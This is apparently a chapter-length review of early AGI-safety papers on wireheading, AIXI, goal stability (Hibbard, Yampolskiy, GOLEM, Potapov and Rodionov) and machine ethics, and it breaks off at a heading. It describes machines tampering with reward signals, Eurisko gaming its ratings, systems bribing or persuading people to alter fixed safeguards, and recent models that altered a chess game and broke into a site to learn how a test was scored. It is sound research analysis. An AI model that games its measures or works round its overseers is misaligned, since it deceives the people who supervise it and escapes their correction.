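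He was less right about the causes. Computing power and data mattered enormously, but a better understanding of the logic of intelligence did not play the part he gave it. Much of the generality came from training large networks to predict text, which is ordinarily considered a narrow task, and few people in 2014 expected general ability to come out of that. Ted Goertzel had already surveyed AGI researchers with his son Ben and Seth Baum. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that most of those researchers favoured combining several techniques over relying on one and doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. Massive funding for a few closely related approaches is roughly what followed, and it produced the most general systems so far.

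The distinction between narrow and general AI has become harder to apply. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI, a system that performs a specific function at human level or better. On a single scale of intelligence, such a system ranks below people even though it matches or beats them at its own task, because it can do so little else. A language model that solves research problems in mathematics but fails at something a child can do has no clear place on that scale. It covers too many tasks to be narrow in Kurzweil's sense, but it is not general in the way the AGI community had hoped for, so it fits neither of Ted Goertzel's two categories.

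## Papers on giving machines safe goals: Hibbard, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov

Omohundro traced the danger of his chess robot to its goal. Five computer scientists whose work came out of the Oxford conferences asked what goal a machine should have instead, and how it could keep that goal while becoming more capable. Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, and Potapov and Rodionov published in the special issue, and Hibbard's paper, which won the 2012 prize, is in the AGI-12 proceedings. Most of their proposals address the problem that a reward-maximising machine may find it easier to take control of its reward than to do what the reward is for.

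### AIXI and the reward signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent of this kind. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, give Hutter's formula for the agent's next action. In slightly simpler notation it is

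*y*ₖ = arg max over *Y* [ max over *p* ( Σ over *q* of 2^(−*l*(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*) ) ].

- *y*ₖ is the action that AIXI takes in cycle *k*, and *Y* stands for each action it could take.
- *p* is a policy, a program that turns what the agent perceives into actions. Only policies that would have produced all its past actions, followed by *Y*, count.
- *q* is a program that could be the environment. It turns the agent's actions into perceptions, each made up of an observation and a reward. Only programs that reproduce every perception so far count.
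- *l*(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This is how AIXI prefers simple explanations.
- *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward from cycle *k* to the last cycle that the agent plans for, if policy *p* meets environment *q*.

AIXI tries every policy against every environment that fits its experience and takes the first step of the best policy. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but researchers can use the formula to work out what an ideal learner would do.

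Suppose such an agent runs a cleaning robot. It earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle for cleaning, out of a maximum of 1, and the reward reaches it through a wire from a sensor in the floor. Two programs fit everything the agent has perceived. In the first, which is 100 bits long, the reward depends on the floor and touching the wire has no effect. In the second, which is 101 bits long, the reward is whatever signal the wire carries. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Rewiring takes two cycles, during which the agent gets no reward.

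With 100 cycles left, cleaning all the time earns 80. Trying the wire and going back to cleaning if nothing happens earns 2/3 × 98 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 98, or about 84.9. So the robot tries the wire, and if the second program is right, it never cleans again. This is wireheading, in which the robot tampers with its reward signal instead of cleaning. With fewer than 26 cycles left, it would have kept cleaning.

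Researchers disagreed about how much harm a wireheading machine would do. According to a footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. But a wireheading machine is harmless only if it doesn't understand how people could interfere. Once the cleaning robot succeeds, anyone who repairs the wire cuts its reward from 1 to 0.8, so if the robot can predict the repair, it has a reason to prevent it.

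### Hibbard's two agents

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, kept AIXI's way of planning but changed what the agent maximises. His agent has a utility function *u*, which gives each history *h* of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. It values histories by two rules:

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + *γ* × max over *a* of *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = Σ over *o* of *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*)

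Here *a* is a possible next action, *o* is an observation that might follow, and *ρ* is the probability the agent assigns to that observation. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest *v*(*ha*). AIXI is the special case in which *u*(*h*) is the latest reward.

Hibbard's alternative was to define utility over the state of the world, as the agent's own model describes it. He had proposed this a year earlier. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that such a function has to take in the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns the model from both. If *z* is a history of the model's internal states, the utility of *h* is

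*u*(*h*) = Σ over *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*) × *u*₀(*h*, *z*),

where *P*(*z* | *h*) is the probability of those states given what the agent has done and seen, and *u*₀ is the value of the states themselves. If *u*₀ counts clean rooms, the cleaning robot gains nothing from rewiring its sensor, because its model includes the rewiring and the rooms in the model are still dirty.

Hibbard thought that such an agent would also have a reason to keep its senses accurate. A robot that can see which of two rooms is dirty will clean the right one, while a robot that has blinded itself will choose correctly half the time. He noted that this holds only if the world is partly random, because an agent that has fully learned a deterministic world can predict everything without looking.

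For the model, Hibbard used the single program *q* that best explains the history, instead of averaging over infinitely many programs as AIXI does. This is the program with the highest *P*(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is its length in bits. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program two bits longer that produces the sequence with certainty scores lower, because the extra bits multiply its score by 1/16 = 0.0625, which is less than 0.128.

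Hibbard's first proposition is that a computer can find the best program in a finite time. Some program of length *n* lists the observations in order, so it explains them with certainty and scores 4^(−*n*). Any program longer than *n* bits must score less, even if it fits perfectly, so the computer only has to check programs of up to *n* bits. The proof is correct but has little practical use. If the listing program is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs to check, and he wrote that feasible methods were still to be found.

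The goal should reflect human values, but Hibbard accepted that people cannot write these down accurately. He compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had beaten rules written by expert linguists. A machine might learn values from people's behaviour in the same way. But learning them well requires a powerful AI, which is only safe if it already has the right values.

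He proposed to escape this circle with two agents. The first, *π*₆, learns the model but does not act in the world. It watches people for a period set by its designers while other AI systems talk with them on its behalf, and then reports the best model it has found. His second proposition is that *π*₆ will report the model accurately and do nothing else. The history is complete before *π*₆ starts computing, so its report cannot change the history, and because it makes no predictions, it cannot choose a report for its effects.

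This proof is also sound, but it covers the easy half of the design, an agent whose only action is to report the answer to a sum. The hard part is building the systems that talk with everyone. These are assumed to be "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", so somebody has to build many safe AIs of human ability before the first stage can begin.

The second agent, *π*ₘ, does act. It uses a model of each person to rate each possible future from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. Hibbard saw that a clever agent could cheat this procedure, so he changed it to prevent that.

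- The agent could alter people's values until they were easy to satisfy. He therefore had the modelled person, as he or she was before *π*ₘ existed, explore a simulation of the future world and rate that.
- It could create new people who were easy to please. Only people alive when *π*ₘ starts count in the average.
- It could neglect people who were badly off. He passed each rating through a function *f* that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − *x*², raising somebody from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.27, and raising somebody from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.13.

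Hibbard thought that *π*ₘ should relearn the model, and probably people's values, from time to time, since values change and children are born. This makes the design somewhat less secure. Proofs that agents will not alter their utility functions assume that the agent evaluates any change using its current function. Here the designers would build in the changes, so the proofs do not apply.

He could not prove that *π*ₘ avoids all unintended behaviour, but he claimed that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible value. This does not follow, since the agent maximises an average over uncertain outcomes. If the present is rated 0.5 and extinction 0.01, a plan with a 99 per cent chance of a world rated 0.6 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction is worth about 0.594, so the agent prefers it to the present. The ratings also come from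 models of people looking at a simulation, and both the models and the simulation could be wrong about a future unlike anything in the history.

Hibbard expected people to use above-human AI in military and economic competition, with goals hostile to some humans by design, and he considered this the greater danger. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he repeated that designers should not think of Omohundro's drives as separate goals. In his view there is only the utility function and the actions that serve it, and he focused on the function because nobody could list all the harmful actions.

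### Yampolskiy on wireheading

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* examined whether any known method would stop a machine from corrupting its own goal. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who put an electrode into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current with a lever. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and ignored food, water and sex until they died. Yampolskiy counted drug use as the human equivalent and, more loosely, counterfeiting money and cheating in exams, where people also get the measure of success without the achievement.

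He found only two cases in machines, both from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules to make discoveries. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found it doing nothing in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making a discovery, and the easiest way to make no errors was to stop. In the other case, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it shared the credit for their success and its own rating rose.

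Neither case involved much intelligence. Eurisko tried changes and kept those that got high ratings, so it could exploit a loophole in the ratings without planning to deceive Lenat.

Yampolskiy collected ways that people had imagined more capable machines might wirehead. A machine might press its own reward button, turn ever more matter into memory to store a larger score, or kill people who could interfere with the reward. It might swap its goal for an easier one or alter people so that they are happy with the world as it is. It could also keep its goal but deceive its own senses. At the 2011 AGI conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had called a device for this a "delusion box".

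He then assessed the remedies.

| Remedy | Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hard-wire the reward function | Likely to work below human level. A superintelligence could break the protection, get somebody else to break it, or influence its designers |
| Let the machine change the function, but reset it regularly | Highly problematic, because the machine can make one temporary change after another |
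| Build in a revulsion against changing it | The same weaknesses as hiding it |
| Armstrong's "utility indifference", which makes the machine indifferent to a chosen event | The machine could get round it by indirect actions or through other agents |
| Laws and other outside controls | Unlikely to work well on machines, though a network of machines might correct its own members |
| Competition, in which machines that wirehead lose out | Plausible up to human level, but a superintelligence without rivals is under no such pressure |
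| Have the machine learn its utility function, as Dewey proposed | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie the utility function to the real world, as Hibbard proposed | The right aim, but it is not obvious how to do it |
| Rely on a rational machine's refusal to wirehead | Widely accepted, but it assumes near-perfect prediction |

The last row was the main point of dispute. By 2011 Dewey, Hibbard, Omohundro and Yudkowsky all held that a sufficiently rational machine would protect its goals. It would judge any change to them by its present utility function, and a future self with other goals would usually do worse by that standard. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die.

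Yampolskiy objected that Gandhi knows what the pill does, while a real agent would have to work out the effects of an unlabelled pill. A superintelligence that judged changes to its reward function correctly 99 per cent of the time would still go astray as soon as someone switched it on, because it would make trillions of decisions every second.

This arithmetic overstates the risk, because few of those trillions of decisions would be about the reward function. A machine that knew it was wrong one time in a hundred could also refuse nearly all changes to that function, since the gain is usually small and the loss may be total. A weaker version of his point still holds. A machine that improves itself has to change some of its parts, and each change carries some risk of altering its goals by accident. If the risk is 1 per cent each time, the machine has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping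 its goals intact through 100 changes. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping them through 1,000 changes, it has to reduce the risk to about one in 10,000 per change.

Yampolskiy's other argument against the consensus is weaker. He suggested that a machine that fully understood its own design might realise that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then pick easier ones. But a machine whose utility function counts chess victories doesn't also aim to satisfy utility functions in general. It would switch to easier goals only if it cared about something like its own satisfaction, as a reward-maximiser does. He also attributed human drug use to a lack of firm goals and cited a study that found more drug experimentation among intelligent people, but this is poor evidence about machines.

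Even a machine that predicts perfectly may have a reason to change its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that if others can partly see a machine's utility function, changing it could help the machine bargain, make believable promises or resist blackmail. Bostrom and Omohundro had already allowed for such cases, which weaken the claim that rational machines keep their goals, at least where other agents can make offers or threats.

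In the last part of his paper, Yampolskiy discussed a machine that keeps its goal but takes it too literally. If ordered to make all people happy, it might surgically fix smiles on their faces, or kill everyone so that nobody is unhappy. He described an internet project that tried to word wishes without loopholes. Its wording of a wish for immortality ran to a long paragraph and still needed a list of corrections. He suggested a new language without ambiguity, but this does not fit well with his later remark that the chance of a critical error grows exponentially as a wish becomes more formal, even in such a language. He concluded that the machine needs human common sense, and that a superintelligence might not have it.

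### Ben Goertzel's GOLEM

Ben Goertzel had worried for some years that an AI system could revise its own code many times and unintentionally end up with different goals. He called this "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008). His paper in the special issue, *GOLEM* (2014), described a "meta-architecture" meant to prevent it, a frame that designers could put around different AI systems, including his own OpenCog. He offered "an informal but careful argument" that the frame may let a system become radically more intelligent while keeping its initial goals, a property he called steadfastness.

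GOLEM has eight parts, as he listed them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

| Part | What it does | Can it change in the "fixed" version? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does at present | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Memory Manager | Decides which observations to store and delete | Yes |
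| Historical Repository | Stores past states, actions and observations | Its contents, but not its structure |
| Goal Evaluator | Scores how well a possible future fulfils the goal | No |
| Tester | Checks how well a candidate Predictor would have forecast the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find candidates and installs the best | No |

The system replaces its Operating Program in steps. The Searcher proposes a candidate program *P*. The Predictor estimates the probability of each possible future *W* if *P* were in control, and the Goal Evaluator gives *W* a score *G*(*W*). The Metaprogram installs the candidate that seems most likely to achieve the goal, that is, the *P* with the largest sum of Pr(*W* | *P*) × *G*(*W*) over all *W*.

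The argument for steadfastness follows from this rule. The system judges every candidate by the same *G*, even one far more intelligent than the present program. A program with other aims would probably lead to futures that score badly, so the Metaprogram would reject it. The rule also answers the simplest kind of wireheading, because *G* scores the predicted future, not a signal the system receives. These futures include the system's own internal states, so the designers can give a low score to those in which somebody has altered the fixed parts.

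At least three of the argument's assumptions could be false. One is that the Goal Evaluator captures what people want. GOLEM preserves whatever goal it starts with, even a badly written one, and it doesn't help people write a good one.

Another assumption is that the Predictor can forecast the behaviour of programs more intelligent than any it has seen. The Tester checks it only against the past, when weaker programs were in control. The search adds to the problem because it favours programs that the Predictor overrates. Suppose that 1,000 candidates each have a 50 per cent chance of achieving the goal, and that the Predictor's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 82 per cent. The Metaprogram will choose that candidate because of the Predictor's error, and the Predictor may have misjudged its aims too.

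The third assumption is that the fixed parts stay fixed. The Operating Program acts in the world, and a sufficiently capable one could gain access to the hardware that runs the Metaprogram, or persuade a person to change it. The low score for such futures helps only if the Predictor predicts them.

Goertzel also considered an "adaptive" GOLEM, in which every part can change. He thought the fixed version was easier to prove safe but the adaptive one could learn better. He also found it peculiar to constrain an advanced mind permanently by the ideas of much less intelligent ones. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he doubted that making some parts of a system unchangeable would work at human level or beyond. He argued that the system would use its changeable parts to get around the fixed ones, and could ask, bribe or bargain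 with others to alter them. This is a serious objection to the fixed GOLEM, similar to Yampolskiy's earlier objection to hiding the reward function.

He proposed replacing fixed parts with "metagoals", goals about how the system's goals may change. Some of these rest on the contraction mapping theorem, according to which a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a constant factor will, when repeated, settle at a single point. If the first revision changes the goals by an amount *d*, and each later one changes them by at most half as much as the one before, then the revisions together cannot move the goals more than 2*d* from the start. He sketched the proofs without full rigour. The remaining difficulty is to show that a real system's revisions shrink in this way, particularly while it is learning things its designers did not foresee.

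### Potapov and Rodionov on learning values

Potapov and Rodionov doubted that anybody could write a safe goal into a machine before switching it on. Such a goal would have to refer to things like people and happiness, and an agent that has just been switched on has no concepts for these. Rewards from humans are no better as a final goal, because the agent may seize the reward channel or force people to send high rewards. Potapov and Rodionov concluded that the agent should value states of the world rather than rewards, and that teachers should use rewards only to start the agent learning values.

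Potapov and Rodionov's proposal is close to Hibbard's, which they cited, but they rejected his division of an agent's life into a stage of learning and a stage of action. New people with unknown values keep being born, so the agent's model of the world is never finished. They also thought the learning stage didn't need to be perfectly safe, because an infant AGI lacks the model of the world it would need to form a dangerous plan. Its values and abilities can grow together, but this is reassuring only if they grow at the same pace. A machine that learned how the world works faster than it learned what people care about would be dangerous until its values caught up.

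The agent needs a way to describe states before it can attach values to them. Each of AIXI's environment programs is a single large program with no part marked as "a happy person". Potapov and Rodionov therefore wanted the agent to divide its experience into pieces and describe them with one shared program *S* and a short description *q*ᵢ of each piece, choosing *S* to make the total length *l*(*S*) + Σ *l*(*q*ᵢ) as small as possible. For photographs of faces, *S* would hold what all faces have in common, and each *q*ᵢ would hold what is particular to one face. The agent can then give values to the descriptions *q*ᵢ, which serve as "generalised states".

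If *S* changes later, the values lose their meaning, since they belong to descriptions in the old scheme. The authors proposed leaving old levels in place and building new ones on top, each describing patterns in the level below. Values on a lower level stay fixed and help to teach the next level. The authors compared this to raising a child. Parents teach a child something more abstract by appealing to what it already values, not by controlling its pleasure directly.

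They tested a simple part of this in a small simulated Markov environment, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It had a start state followed by ten levels of five states each. The agent moved up a level with every action and returned to the start from the top. Every move brought a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, which stood for bodily pleasure. One state on the top level was dangerous, and the only action available there brought a "social" reward of −100. All other social rewards were zero.

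The agent learned with SARSA, a standard method that keeps a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward it expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move it corrects the entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [ *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, *γ* discounts the future, and *α* sets the size of the correction. In the first stage the agent received both kinds of reward. The experimenters then saved its table as *Q*′, changed all the somatic rewards at random and stopped the social ones. After that, some agents received only somatic rewards. Others also received an inner reward of (1 − *γ*) × *γ*ₘ × *Q*′(*s*, *a*) at each step, where *γ*ₘ adjusts the weight given to what was learned in the first stage. The factor 1 − *γ* keeps the sum of these inner rewards from growing too large, since the agent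 collects one at every step.

| World | Measure | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop | Social rewards stop, agent keeps *Q*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcomes, four actions per state | Average reward | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| | "Bad states", per cent | 2.1 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| Random outcomes, two actions per state | Average reward | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| | "Bad states", per cent | 9.2 | 78.4 | 8.9 |
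| Random outcomes, more regular layout | Average reward | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |
| | "Bad states", per cent | 3.1 | 60.0 | 2.1 |

The average includes the social reward even for agents that no longer received it. An agent that kept its old table avoided danger about as well as one whose teachers never stopped teaching. The percentages are hard to interpret. They cannot be shares of all actions, because an agent that took the −100 action 78 per cent of the time would average about −78, not −1.14. The comparison between the agents is still clear because both measures support the same conclusion.

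The result has limited relevance to wireheading because no action in the experiment's world let the agent touch its reward channel. The experiment therefore could not show whether learned values would stop the agent from doing so. It also gave the agent ready-made states, although finding good descriptions of states was the hard part of the proposal. The test does support the claim that an agent can keep avoiding a danger after its teachers fall silent and its other rewards change.

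Permanent teaching would be a burden, so Potapov and Rodionov also wanted the agent to work out values by watching others. They added to AIXI's models a prior assumption that the world may contain other agents with their own goals, and called this "ethical bias". With no other agents in the model, the design reduces to AIXI. An agent that takes on the values it finds in this way has "universal empathy".

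In a further simulation, two agents acted in the same world. The authors compared how many bits it takes to describe the first agent's experience with and without a second agent in the model. The model with two agents is longer at first because it has to include the other agent's rewards and way of learning. After enough cycles it becomes shorter, because it predicts events that otherwise look random. An agent that prefers short explanations would therefore infer that another agent exists.

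The first agent then had to infer the second agent's values without seeing its actions or rewards. It repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often that state came up again, and then did the same with another action. A higher count suggested that the second agent valued the action's result, so the first agent used the counts as estimates of the second agent's values. The second agent did about as well as when the first received the second's rewards directly, and much better than when the first pursued only its own rewards.

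The method works only if the other agent deserves imitation. Potapov and Rodionov assumed for simplicity that the "mature" agents had perfect values. But people often return to what harms them, and a rule that counts visits would record an addict's visits as a preference. They left open how to combine the values of different agents and what should count as an agent. They also asked whether an empathic machine might treat the Universe as an agent and adopt its goals, and whether that would be safe.

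### How far the four proposals go

| Author | Who supplies the goal | What is meant to keep it stable | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | Everyone alive when the second agent starts, through a learned model | The agent rates futures by people's values as they were before it acted | Proofs about the first agent, arguments about the second |
| Yampolskiy | Left for later work | No remedy that he trusts above a certain level of ability | Two historical cases and argument |
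| Ben Goertzel | The designers, through the Goal Evaluator | Unchanging parts that judge every new program | Informal argument |
| Potapov and Rodionov | Teachers, then more mature agents | Fixed values on the lower levels of description | Small simulations, and no proof of safety |

The only proofs are Hibbard's, and they are about *π*₆, an agent that does not act. He could prove that it does nothing unintended because he had removed its choices. For *π*ₘ, which has to act among people, he relied on argument, as the others did. The table also suggests a trade-off. Goertzel's designers must write down the goal but know what the system is supposed to preserve, whereas Potapov and Rodionov's teachers can skip that step but cannot be sure what the machine has learned. Yampolskiy's doubts apply to both approaches, because a written goal may have loopholes and a learned one may be wrong.

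Everitt and Hutter later combined some of these ideas in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Although Hutter had devised AIXI, he and Everitt agreed that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents, which have an incentive to take over the reward sensor. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. It could still choose actions that produce convenient evidence, so they added a constraint on its actions, defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs.

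Work in 2025 and 2026 has supported the diagnosis these papers share better than their remedies. The language models that altered a chess game instead of winning it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, both went after the measure of success, much as Eurisko had. Neither was a clear case of an agent seizing its own reward, since the models were not learning from rewards at the time. Developers now train language models partly on people's comparisons of different answers. This supports Hibbard's guess that machines would learn human values better from examples than from written rules, though the models learn a stand-in for people's judgement and not his model of each person. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine" would need a proof before each change to its own code. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for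 Personal Singularity* (2026), practical systems use performance tests instead. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of modified coding agents and judges them by benchmark scores. Like GOLEM, it relies on evidence instead of proof, but a benchmark score is a proxy for what people want, and Yampolskiy had warned that simple optimisers would always be liable to corrupt such proxies.

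## Papers on ethics for machines and duties to them: Brundage, Kornai and Sandberg

Hibbard, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov looked for a safe goal for a machine. Another way to make machines behave well is machine ethics, which aims to give them moral rules or the ability to make moral judgements. Brundage critiqued this approach in the special issue. Kornai thought morality might bind a sufficiently rational machine even if nobody had programmed it in. Sandberg asked what people would owe to a machine that copied a brain.

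### Brundage on the limits of machine ethics

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Brundage argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world.

The limit that comes from ethics would remain even for a machine with unlimited computing power and perfect information. If a patient refuses her medicine, a care robot programmed to maximize health might trick her into swallowing the pill, while one programmed to respect people's choices would leave her alone. Philosophers disagree on how to weigh health against choice, so the programmers have to pick a view that may be wrong, and the robot will then repeat any mistake with every patient. In some dilemmas, every option wrongs somebody. Müller's editorial, *Risks of general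 artificial intelligence*, describes the limitations Brundage identifies as "deeply rooted in the nature of ethics itself".

Even if everyone agreed on a moral theory, the robot would still have to work out what the theory required. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and each action has consequences that lead to others. Any real machine therefore takes shortcuts, and even those that are usually right will sometimes give a wrong answer. Better hardware makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

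Kornai's paper gives a good example of how gaps in our knowledge of the world limit moral judgment. The inventor of freon, the refrigerator gas, could not have foreseen that releasing it would damage the ozone layer. Neither a better moral theory nor a faster computer would have helped him, because nobody yet knew the relevant chemistry.

Brundage also claimed that machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes, even if researchers "solved" it technically. This is plausible because the outcome depends on more than how one machine behaves. A delivery robot that never hurts anybody may still put drivers out of work. If 999 of a thousand laboratories give their powerful machines excellent morals, the last one can still use its machine to make a weapon. Moral limits may also slow a machine down, which would give competitors a reason to remove them.

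A defender of machine ethics can accept nearly all of this and still think the work worthwhile, just as cars need brakes even though brakes do not prevent every crash. Moor had made a similar point in Thessaloniki when he warned against refusing to take a first step towards ethical robots. Whether this reply is good enough depends on the stakes. Many patients benefit if a hospital robot's decisions improve from 95 to 99 per cent correct, but 99 per cent is far too low for a superintelligence if one mistake could be final.

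There is also a technical reply to the charge that moral duties conflict too much for a program to handle. Imagine a clinic's record-keeping program with three duties. It ought not to leak patients' records. If it does not leak them, it ought not to alarm patients with a warning. If it does leak them, it ought to warn the patients. Suppose it has leaked them. In the simplest logics of obligation, the first two duties imply that it ought not to send a warning, and the third implies that it ought to, which is a contradiction. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) avoids this by using a logic with a conditional obligation, O(φ | σ), meaning that φ ought to be the case given σ. The duty to warn applies given a leak and the duty not to warn applies given no leak, so they never conflict.

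The logic lets a machine keep reasoning after something goes wrong, and people can read its principles and check them. But somebody still has to choose the principles, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote that no consensus on them was in sight. The logic also does not address Brundage's last claim, because a rival who does not want an ethical machine will not install it.

### Kornai's search for a bound

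In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) looked for the least morality that would guarantee that general AI poses no existential threat, rather than a complete ethics that would tell a machine what to do in every situation. He modelled this approach on the mathematician's method of bounds, in which a rough estimate is enough if it settles the question.

Kornai illustrated the method with a person who owns a thousand books and wants to keep the best 500. The number of ways to choose them is larger than 4⁵⁰⁰ / 1001, or about 10²⁹⁸. A computer that compares a billion selections per second would need more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds to check them all, far longer than the universe will last, so the exact number isn't needed to know that this plan will fail. He then pointed out that some bounds hold for any machine. An AGI cannot square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its utility function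 and however often it rewrites its own code. He wanted to bind AGIs to a moral principle in the same way.

Kornai thought that only mathematics could provide the necessary certainty. In an appendix he estimated that mass extinctions happen about once in 10⁸ years, and he required an AGI to be no more dangerous than that. He assumed that a processor could perform at most one operation per Planck time, which he put at 10⁵⁶ operations a year. The machine could therefore make at most one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations. Physicists can measure even the best-known quantities to only about 12 digits, so he concluded that no physical safety device would be reliable enough.

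One of these figures is wrong. A Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which allows roughly 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year, so the requirement should be nearer one error in 10⁵⁹. That is still far beyond 12 digits. A more serious weakness is that the precision of a measurement doesn't show how reliable a lock can be. Engineers combine safeguards. Six independent ones that each fail once in 10¹¹ operations would all fail together only once in 10⁶⁶. The better argument against physical locks is that a clever machine would look for a weakness that all six share.

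Kornai counted three well-hidden errors among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, and concluded that at least one paper in a million is wrong. He therefore wanted a short argument that a computer could check. Two people took two weeks to check the first Sylow theorem, a basic result about finite groups, with the proof assistant Coq. The Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original proof fills 255 pages, took fifteen people six years, though many of them worked part-time.

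### Gewirth's argument, step by step

Kornai's moral principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth claimed to derive it from only the fact that somebody acts for a purpose. He called such a being a prospective purposive agent, and Kornai thought any AGI would be one just by being an AGI. Kornai gave the main steps of Gewirth's argument using the numbering of Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending it.

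| Step | What the agent must accept | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I do something voluntarily for a purpose | Denying it would also be something I do for a purpose |
| 2 | My purpose is good, by my own definition of "good" | I would not pursue it if I did not value it |
| 3 | My freedom and well-being are necessary for my acting at all | Without them I could not pursue this purpose or any other |
| 4 | My freedom and well-being are necessary goods | I must value what every purpose of mine requires |
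| 5 | I have a right to my freedom and well-being, though perhaps nobody else does | I cannot accept that others may take away what I must have |
| 9 | Other agents have a right to theirs | I claimed my right because I am an agent, and so are they |
| 13 | Every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being | This combines steps 5 and 9 |

The "right" in step 5 is a claim right, meaning other people have a duty not to interfere. Gewirth concluded from step 13 that an agent must respect the freedom and well-being of those it affects as well as its own. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency and held that any agent that rejects it contradicts itself.

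Kornai noticed that the freedom and well-being in step 3 are among the means that Omohundro and Bostrom thought almost any machine would seek. A chess robot that resists being unplugged already acts as though it accepted steps 1 to 4. Omohundro saw this as the source of the danger, while Kornai hoped that a robot that could follow the argument to the end would find that it owed people the same protection.

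The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. The chess robot needs electricity, so it wants people to leave the plug alone, and it may do a great deal to make sure they do. It does not have to believe that they have a duty to. Gewirth's answer is that an agent who denied the duty would be accepting that others may deprive it of something it must value. But the robot can oppose being unplugged without any opinion on what people may or may not do, just as someone who thinks there are no duties can want to live as much as anyone else.

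Step 9 is also open to dispute. The robot's claim in step 5 rests on its own needs, as it sees them. Consistency requires the robot to admit that you will make the same claim from your point of view, but it is less clear that consistency requires the robot to act on your claim.

Many philosophers have resisted the argument. According to Kornai, E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth turned wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", and Kai Nielsen thought that the central thesis had to be wrong somewhere and that the task was to find where. *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) refers to "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's claim. Kornai was happy with Bond's description, because if wickedness is incompetence, more competent machines will be less wicked. He answered Nielsen by proposing to replace the philosophical debate with a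 formal proof.

Kornai wrote that morality would bind AGIs "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive". He thought that the argument, if shown to be free of error, would defeat the orthogonality thesis, but only for AGIs able to understand it. Müller's editorial left out the need for a proof. He wrote that, on Kornai's view, Gewirth's argument shows that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily come to understand what is moral. Kornai's paper proposes research and makes a claim about what would follow if the research succeeded.

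### What the computer proof settles

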